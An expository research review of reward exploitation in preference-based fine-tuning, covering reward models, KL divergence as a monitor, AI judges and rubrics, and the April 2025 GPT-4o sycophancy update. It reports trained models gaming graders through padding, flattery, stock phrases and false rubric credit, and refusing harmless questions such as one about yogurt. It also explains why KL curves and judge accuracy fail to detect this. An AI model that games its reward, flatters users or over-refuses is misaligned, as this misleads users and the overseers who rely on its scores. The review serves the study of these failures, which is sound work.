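# Reward exploitation in preference-based fine-tuning, and whether KL divergence detects it

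## Preference graders, KL divergence and what detection would require

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. A developer takes a model that already writes fluent text and trains it to give the kind of response that people prefer. People cannot score every response used in this training, so an automatic grader, usually another model, scores them instead. The grader makes mistakes, so training can push the language model towards whatever the grader overrates. The score then rises while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls. This is reward exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking.

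Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use it during fine-tuning to measure and limit how far a model moves from its starting point. Many also monitor it for signs of trouble, but it may be a poor way to detect problems even if it limits the model's movement well.

### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, known as RLHF. Pretraining on large bodies of text teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations then teaches it to follow instructions. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well with that network.

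During the last of these stages, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes a single training step, in which the policy responds to a prompt, the grader scores the response, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The slightly changed policy then repeats the step with new prompts. In the experiments in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the grader scored only the complete response, and every token before the last received zero, so the algorithm had no information about what in the response led to the score.

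That number is the proxy reward. Apart from any penalty the developer adds, it alone determines which responses training favours. If the grader scores a confident wrong answer 0.9 and a hesitant right one 0.7, training favours the wrong one.

### Fitting the grader

Annotators find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either a mark. A reward model turns such comparisons into marks. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores r₁ and r₂:

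P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To build the reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number as the score, and adjust the weights to maximize the predicted probability of the annotators' actual choices.

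Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves the fit unchanged, so a proxy reward of 3 means nothing by itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. A comparison also records which response the annotator chose, but not why. In an example Liu and colleagues give from a public dataset, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The other, whose answer the annotator preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. Presumably the annotator chose that answer for the name, but the label would be the same if they had chosen it for its length or polite caution.

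AI feedback uses the same method but replaces the annotator with a language model. Lee and colleagues showed a language model a text with two candidate summaries and recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2". They rescaled these to sum to one, which gave a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. When they swapped the order of the candidates, the smallest labelling model preferred the same position in 56% of cases and the largest in 18%, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on the labels. In a second design, they dropped the reward model and had the language model score each response from 1 to 10 during training. Here, "AI judge" means a language model used in either role.

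AI labels are attractive because they are cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 prices. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels, a difference within statistical noise. Yet the reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human preferences only 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore an uncertain guide to how it behaves once a policy is trained to maximise its score.

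Some judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the proxy reward is the weighted share of marks in the response's favour. A rubric is easier to inspect than a bare score, but the reward is still a proxy, and it can be wrong because the judge misreads something or the rubric leaves something out.

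### KL divergence in a small case

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before training, favours A. After some training, the current policy favours C.

| Response | Reference probability | Current probability | ln(current ÷ reference) | Current probability × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.693 | −0.208 |
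| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.386 | 0.555 |

The KL divergence is the sum of the last column, 0.347. The general formula is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π is the current policy, π_ref the reference policy, and the sum runs over all responses y. In the rest of the text this quantity goes by the name reference KL. Single terms can be negative, as for A, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat; with logarithms to base 2 the same divergence would come to half a bit.

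KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. Weighting by the reference policy's probabilities and inverting each ratio gives 0.277. RLHF uses the version weighted by the current policy, which most heavily penalizes responses that the policy now gives often and the reference policy gave rarely.

Real prompts have far too many possible responses for such a table. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, shows the usual shortcut, which is to sample responses from the current policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. Each response's difference is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can accumulate more nats than a short one at the same drift per token. Per-token and per-response figures are not comparable.

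Best-of-n sampling illustrates the size of a nat. It draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one the grader scores highest. Gao and colleagues compute its KL divergence from that model as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 nats for the best of 4, about 6 for the best of 1,000, and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

### Penalty, limit and monitor

The standard training objective for a prompt x combines the grader's score r with the divergence:

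maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the expected proxy reward over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of KL divergence. If the grader in the example above gives A and B one point each and C three points, the reference policy averages 1.2 and the current policy 1.8. The reference policy has no penalty, so its objective is also 1.2. At β = 0.5, the current policy's penalty is 0.17, which leaves 1.63, an improvement on the reference policy. At β = 2, the penalty is 0.69, which leaves 1.11, worse than the reference policy.

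Both Liu et al. and Lambert derive an exact solution to the objective. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, the three responses have probabilities of 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45. The calculation does not use C's true worth, so the solution is the same even if C is flattering nonsense that deserves no points.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early paper on the method, uses KL divergence as a penalty and gives several reasons for it, but warning of exploitation is not one of them. The penalty rewards variety and keeps the policy near the range of text on which the reward model is valid. In the story-continuation tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the annotators judged only style.

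KL can also serve as a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the problem as maximising the proxy reward subject to a reference KL of at most K, and describe such a "divergence budget" as the consensus recipe against overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. The two jobs can share one mechanism. Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues picked a target KL and let a controller chase it, raising β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. (Step KL, the divergence between the policies before and after a single update, is a different quantity with thresholds of its own.)

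KL divergence's remaining use is as a monitor. Lambert reports that practitioners watch the KL curve during training and take a very large value as a sign of a bug or a broken model. Nothing here contradicts that, but it is a weaker claim than saying that KL warns of reward exploitation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists KL tracking among the detection methods used during training, but describes it as a way to detect large global shifts and criticises it for ignoring the direction in which the policy moves. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) treats the reward and KL curves as the standard training dashboard and argues that together they give no signal when quality starts to fall, because the reward rises and KL stays within its bound, as planned, and only a separate evaluation reveals the loss.

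The claim that KL divergence gives "no signal" seems too strong. Gao and colleagues, whose work the argument relies on, also found that quality peaked at a consistent KL for a fixed optimisation method and reward model. Someone who knew that value in advance could use the KL curve as a warning, but the dashboard doesn't provide it.

Using KL as a penalty can interfere with using it as a monitor. If a controller holds KL at a target, the curve will be roughly flat whether or not the policy is exploiting the grader, so a flat curve mostly shows that the controller works. Developers can also monitor KL without penalizing it. Lambert notes that several recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty, and shows an open training run with β = 0 in which the developers still logged KL. Reward climbed in that run while KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls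 healthy. The grader was an automatic correctness check rather than a reward model, but the run still shows that a rising KL doesn't prove something is wrong.

### What would count as a detector

To count as a detector of reward exploitation, a monitor should meet three conditions. Its value must rise when exploitation begins and stay below the alarm threshold while the policy is truly improving. Developers must also be able to set that threshold without already knowing the policy's true quality.

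The last condition is easy to overlook because the right KL threshold is easy to find once a run is finished and its true quality is known. But that threshold applies to one run, and a developer with a new grader needs a rule for setting it beforehand. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the right threshold changed with the size of the reward model. Aouad and colleagues propose setting the KL budget according to the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. This is at least the right kind of rule, since the developer knows that number before training. But their formula also contains a term, which they describe as stylised, for how far comparisons made on one prompt carry over to another, so it does not yet give a threshold in nats.

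A detector can miss exploitation, so the developer may release a worse model. It can also raise a false alarm on a policy that is improving, so the developer discards real progress. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, so catching every bad run is weak evidence that a detector works unless it has also been tested on good runs.

Both errors occur even with fairly direct tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward exploitation by coding agents, uses hidden tests as one detection method. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones appears to be exploiting the reward. When the researchers reviewed flagged cases by hand, they found honest attempts that failed to generalise, as well as programs that passed the hidden tests without a genuine solution.

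KL can make both errors because it depends only on the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses, not on the quality of those responses. In the three-response example, the divergence is 0.347 nats whether C is the correct answer that the reference policy seldom found or nonsense that the grader overrates. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the proxy reward or the true one, while extremely small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Experiments are needed to determine how often either happens in practice.

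Exploitation and overoptimisation need not begin together, because a policy can learn real skills and tricks at the same time. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the rubric criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. In the medical run with their weaker judge, stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of that credit in the first measured window, when the policy was still improving by the stronger judges' score. A detector designed to trigger when quality falls would have caught this exploitation late.

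### The reference evaluator and its costs

To check whether an alarm was right, a researcher needs some access to true quality. Liu and colleagues still call human judgement the gold standard, but it is expensive. Gao and colleagues explain that it is especially expensive here because the effects are small, each estimate takes many labels, and fitting a curve takes many estimates over the course of training.

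They therefore replaced human judges with a reference evaluator, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies alone and used the reference evaluator to measure the true reward. In this setup, the true reward can be computed exactly at any checkpoint. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter evaluator, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

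Other studies use different graders. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), use GPT-4 to measure how often a policy's response beats the one in the dataset. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses GPT-4's judgments, to test whether a detection signal stops training at a good time. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies. For tasks with checkable answers, an answer key is enough.

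Gao and colleagues use a large reward model in place of human judgment. They acknowledge that this design measures the gap between the proxy and the large model, but not the gap between the large model and what people want. Annotators sometimes choose responses that only appear to meet their wishes, and an evaluator trained on those choices will score such responses highly. Gao and colleagues add that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy and the evaluator make the same error, a policy that exploits it registers as improved, so studies of this kind probably undercount exploitation. A monitor that failed to flag such a policy would then be counted as correct.

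Checks against human experts help only partly. The panel members in Mahmoud and colleagues' study scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with experts' pass-or-fail marks on which 100 is perfect. That is within the range of agreement among human graders. But the stronger of the two training judges scored 80.2 on medical questions and 80.1 on science, no worse than the panel meant to check it. The test also used responses from ordinary GPT-4 models, not from policies trained for hundreds of steps to score well with judges. The researchers therefore treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

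The evaluator's instructions matter as well as which model is used. For the medical run with the stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare the trained policy with the starting model, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. A monitor that raised no alarm during that run would therefore be correct according to the comparison with the rubric, but would have missed a case of reward exploitation according to the one without it.

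## How optimisation finds the errors of a learned reward model

A reward model can be right on average and still overrate the responses it scores highest. Suppose the quality of a response is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and the reward model adds an error of −1, 0 or +1, also equally likely and unrelated to the quality. The errors average zero over the nine combinations. The only combination that scores 4, the maximum, has a quality of 3 and an error of +1. Two combinations score 3, one with a quality of 3 and no error and the other with a quality of 2 and an error of +1, so their average error is +0.5. Selecting high-scoring responses therefore selects ones that are overrated on average, even though the reward model has no general tendency to overrate.

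### Quality plus noise

Gao and colleagues state the general rule for a score that equals quality Q plus independent noise Z. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a response with score s is

E[Q | score = s] = E[Q] + (s − E[Q] − E[Z]) · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

The term in brackets is how far the score is above average, and the variance ratio is the share of that distance that reflects real quality. When the variances are equal, the share is half, so a response that scores four points above average is, on average, two points better than average, and the other two points are noise. The same is true of the nine combinations above, where the top score is two points above average but its quality is only one point above. The share of the apparent gain that is real rises to 80% if the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, and falls to 20% if it has four times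 the variance.

Best-of-n sampling illustrates the effect of increasingly strong selection. The figures below assume that quality and noise each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Responses drawn | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality | Expected noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

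The first tenfold increase in effort adds about 1.1 points of quality, the second 0.7 and the third 0.5. The gains shrink because extreme responses are rare, while the split between quality and noise stays at half and half. Expected quality never falls as the score rises, because a ratio of variances cannot be negative. At worst, optimising against a reward model that is almost pure noise wastes the effort.

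The ratio can worsen during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that a policy's responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training, and that the reward model then gives them nearly identical scores. If the noise exceeds the remaining differences in quality, the algorithm may reinforce some responses more or less at random. That would stall progress but wouldn't explain a decline.

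Gao and colleagues did find that true reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward climbed. They conclude that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions, as it would if rare errors were enormous, or something besides noise contributes to the decline.

### Errors that recur

Best-of-n has to find an overrated response again for every prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it can make the policy produce overrated responses across prompts, provided the reward model's error follows some recognisable feature of the text. For example, if the reward model overrates replies that open with a compliment, training on every prompt pushes the policy towards opening with one. Errors that vary haphazardly between responses do not push the policy in a consistent direction.

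Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make this precise for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The direction of drift depends on the covariance, under the starting policy, between agreeing with the user's stated belief and the learned reward. To a first approximation, that comes down to a difference between two averages. The same calculation works for any behaviour. If a share p of the starting policy's responses to a prompt show it, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective changes that share, while the optimisation is still weak, by about

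(1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average score with the behaviour − average score without it)

Suppose 20% of responses agree with a mistaken user and score half a point more on average than the rest. Optimising with β = 10 raises their share to about 20.8%, and a smaller β raises it further. Neither the formula nor the exact solution contains a term for response quality. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and caused behavioural drift in every configuration they considered.

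### Why quality can fall

Quality can fall while the score rises only if the two become uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Gao and colleagues think the main reason this happens is that training moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons that annotators saw, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Beyond the lengths in those comparisons, extra length adds nothing and eventually does harm, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. Huang and colleagues add that the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes, so the mismatch between the policy's responses and the reward model's training data grows as training goes on.

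Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recorded a severe collapse of this kind. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare its responses with the starting policy's on a benchmark of general instructions. After an adjustment for length, the best checkpoint won about 70% of the comparisons, but by the end of one pass through the training prompts, the policy won 0.1%. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "captivating cosmic threads".

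Fu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the reward model's scores into a predicted chance of beating the starting policy's response. For most of the methods that rescaled the reward, the prediction matched the actual win rate reasonably well until it passed 0.8, after which the win rate dropped suddenly. If the reward model's errors had been independent, normally distributed noise, the win rate would have kept rising, only more slowly than predicted. The sudden drop looks much more like the result of a reward model scoring responses unlike those it was trained on.

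Part of the collapse may have been a failure of the training algorithm, PPO. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a partly written response will earn, and Fu and colleagues suspect that very large rewards destabilised the critic. They saw no reward exploitation when they switched to GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. The win rate fell slightly late in the GRPO run, but the proxy reward fell too. However, the PPO run's proxy reward kept rising as its win rate fell, so the reward model did give the garbled text high scores.

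The other candidate is a feature that correlates with quality in the data but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues again use length as the example. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to reward length, but a policy doesn't make its answers more informative just by making them longer.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a "love" reaction from users. Users tended to leave that reaction at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Moderately optimising the chatbot for this reward raised the share of its messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2%, and aggressive optimisation raised it to 2.8%. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and in some conversations the aggressively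 optimised version said "bye" on every turn.

Gao and colleagues expect correlations of this sort to behave much like noise, raising the score without a matching gain in quality. That seems right only if the feature itself does no harm. Ending conversations early makes a chatbot worse, and padding takes up the reader's time, so a correlation that was harmless in the data can lower quality once the policy acts on it.

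### Documented exploits

The longest-documented error is a preference for longer responses. Wang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues in which responses grew steadily longer over training, and length accounted for a large part of the gains usually credited to preference training. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparison runs, training a 3-billion-parameter model lengthened its average response by 47% and raised its win rate on a standard benchmark from 15.8% to 26.4%. With a correction for length, the win rate rose only from 15.5% to 21.4%. The correction removes a little under half of the gain, but a real improvement remains.

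A reward model can give a long answer a high score even when the answer is wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of best-of-n sampling, shows a response to a mathematical question whose reward score was at the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. The response had many reasoning steps and a detailed explanation, but its result was wrong and it did not follow the required format.

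Removing length from the reward does not always prevent reward exploitation. Fu and colleagues tested a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, and trained the policy on the quality output alone. The final responses were four times as long as the starting policy's and won none of the comparisons.

Excessive caution is another exploit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* lists among its examples of reward exploitation replies that open with "I'm sorry, I cannot", which the researchers label overly cautious. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second one, not used in training, penalised them. As the weight on harmlessness grew, the scores from reward models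 not used in training fell for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The problem did not arise on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusal was the right response. Presumably the reward model had learned to favour refusals without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Flattery is harder to measure because agreement is often correct. Wang and colleagues trace it to raters who prefer responses that affirm their own views, a preference the reward model learns. They distinguish stock phrases of agreement, which a simple penalty can suppress, from arguments that support the user's belief and omit the counterevidence. They also cite tests of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring the user's views.

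Policies exploit formatting in a similar way. Huang and colleagues list markdown, emojis and particular short phrases among the exploited patterns. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) explains that a small bias can grow large because the reward model keeps scoring the policy's latest responses, so each round of training can build on the bias of the last.

Some exploits would be hard to guess in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks for 200 steps each (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). In the first, it replied to patients as a counsellor, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, it wrote short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the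 end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither word is a fault in a single response, so a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot detect the repetition.

The reward model's score kept rising in both tasks, while scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. Baldo and colleagues then repeated the training with a second language model that looked for such habits every five steps and wrote penalties against them. This raised the final benchmark scores to 3.80 and 60.5, although the reward model scored these policies lower than the unpenalised ones. This is good evidence that the habits, or whatever came with them, were lowering quality.

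### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reward exploitation has also affected a publicly released model. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

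The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen cases where the chatbot's memory of a user increased sycophancy, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

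Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

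The user trial was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI's trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the trial. The standard evaluations were a separate check, but OpenAI says they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, which left the testers' unease as the only sign of the problem.

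OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed. It also did not publish reward or KL curves for the update, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had moved unusually far from its starting point. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

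### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy was about 70%. The policy was trained against this same reward model both when it won 70% of its comparisons and when it won 0.1%. Developers therefore cannot distinguish the two situations using only the reward model's accuracy measured before training.

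A reward model can be accurate on random pairs of responses and still fail badly under optimisation. For example, it might rank everything correctly except for one kind of nonsense, which it scores above all else and which makes up one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses. About 99.8% of random pairs contain no nonsense, so the reward model's accuracy on random pairs is at least 99.8%. A held-out set of a few hundred comparisons might not contain any of this nonsense. But the highest-scoring of 10 responses is nonsense 1% of the time, the highest-scoring of 100 almost 10%, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63%. Training can make nonsense even more common. With β = 0.1, if the nonsense scores one point more than everything else, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gives it about 96% of the probability.

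Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. Ranking two responses in the wrong order counts the same whether their scores differ by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. But the policy learns from the scores themselves, so the larger error affects it much more.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes training take at least ten times as long, other things being equal. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore raise true quality more slowly than a much less accurate one. The variance also depends on the policy,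 so a reward model may train one policy well and barely improve another. This means accuracy alone isn't enough to rank reward models by how well they train a policy, though the result concerns speed and doesn't show that accurate reward models are easy to exploit.

Experiments support this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with the results of using them in PPO training. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. When the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, reward models with top scores often failed to improve the policy.

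Accuracy is still useful for judging a reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance, and the policies optimised against them were also poor. Huang and colleagues updated a reward model throughout training by feeding it the policy's internal activations. Its accuracy rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, and the resulting policies also improved. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy is a much weaker reason to trust one, because the test responses seldom come from the policy that will be optimised against it.

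Razin and colleagues note that the reward model's accuracy during training matters on the training prompts and on the current policy's own responses. Measuring this accuracy would require new preference labels as the policy changes, and developers build reward models to avoid that expense. Even after Baldo and colleagues corrected their reward model by retraining it on the habits they had discovered, further training of the policy led to reward exploitation.

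## How AI judges and rubrics are exploited

A reward model's errors come from a fixed set of comparisons, and correcting them usually means training the model again. An AI judge is easier to repair because it takes instructions, so a developer can give it a checklist or ask it to reason before answering. The developer can also replace it with a stronger model. Policies still learn to exploit AI judges, and sometimes also fool the stronger evaluator meant to detect the exploitation.

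### How a verdict becomes a reward

The simplest verdict is a single score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges score each response from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 7.1. Two responses that would both get a 7 can therefore earn different rewards, so training can respond to small differences in quality, but also in how well a response exploits the judge.

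When a judge only has to decide whether an answer is right, the score can be the share of favourable votes it gives when asked repeatedly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked the same judge eight times, so six favourable votes gave a score of 0.75. Repeating the question averages out random errors, but not an error that the judge makes every time.

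A judge can also compare responses in pairs. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judge compared each response with all the others to the same prompt, and the reward was the share of comparisons it won. This took about six times as long as training with single scores. The average training reward also can't show progress, because one response's win is another's loss. A consistent judge therefore gives every group of responses an average of one half, however good they are, so Liu and colleagues measured progress against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. When Kenton and colleagues tried pairwise judging on mathematical problems, the policy exploited the judge faster than with single verdicts, although pairwise judging might seem harder to exploit because the judge may see a correct answer next to a wrong one.

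A rubric splits the verdict into many smaller ones. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for properties the response should have and negative for those it should not. The judge returns g = 1 if it finds the property and g = 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = [ Σ w·g (over criteria with w > 0) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (over criteria with w < 0) ] / Σ |w|

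and always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for stating the right dose, 3 for warning about a drug interaction and −2 for recommending an unnecessary scan. A response that states the dose, omits the warning and recommends no scan earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge mistakes a vague remark about other medicines for the warning, the response earns 1.0. A proper warning would earn no more than that, so the policy has no reason to learn to write one.

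### Which errors a policy finds first

A policy can exploit a judge's error only if some of its responses trigger that error. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that compare answers to math problems with a reference answer. These judges sometimes accepted responses that contained no solution. For 14 such patterns, the paper measures how often the starting policy wrote the pattern and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplies the two rates. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns a reward in 1.2% of responses. One that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.5% of responses earns a reward in 0.45%, so the policy has fewer chances to learn it.

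The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. The product predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often became established later.

Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, probably because GRPO scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight earns a reward, its adjusted score is about 2.5, but if six do, each of those six scores about 0.5. On a hard prompt, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only response to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

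As with reward models, a judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933. On hard prompts, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

In these experiments, the original policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to write them more often. Their method therefore predicts which exploit training will favor when the policy already produces several, but not whether an ordinary policy would learn any of them.

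Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built a weakness into the judge instead. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. It learned sooner when good answers early in training tended to have the feature, probably because training for quality then also made the feature more common and gave the policy more chances to collect the bonus. This pattern fits Lyu and colleagues' result, though it rests on only six runs.

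The damage was sometimes severe. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Credit for criteria the response does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy without planting any flaws for it to exploit. They trained it on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. All the runs included a small KL penalty. The reference evaluator, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

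Their exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's new credit is false. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, they list the criteria for which the policy has credit now but did not have it at the previous checkpoint. The rate is

total weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / total weight of all newly credited criteria

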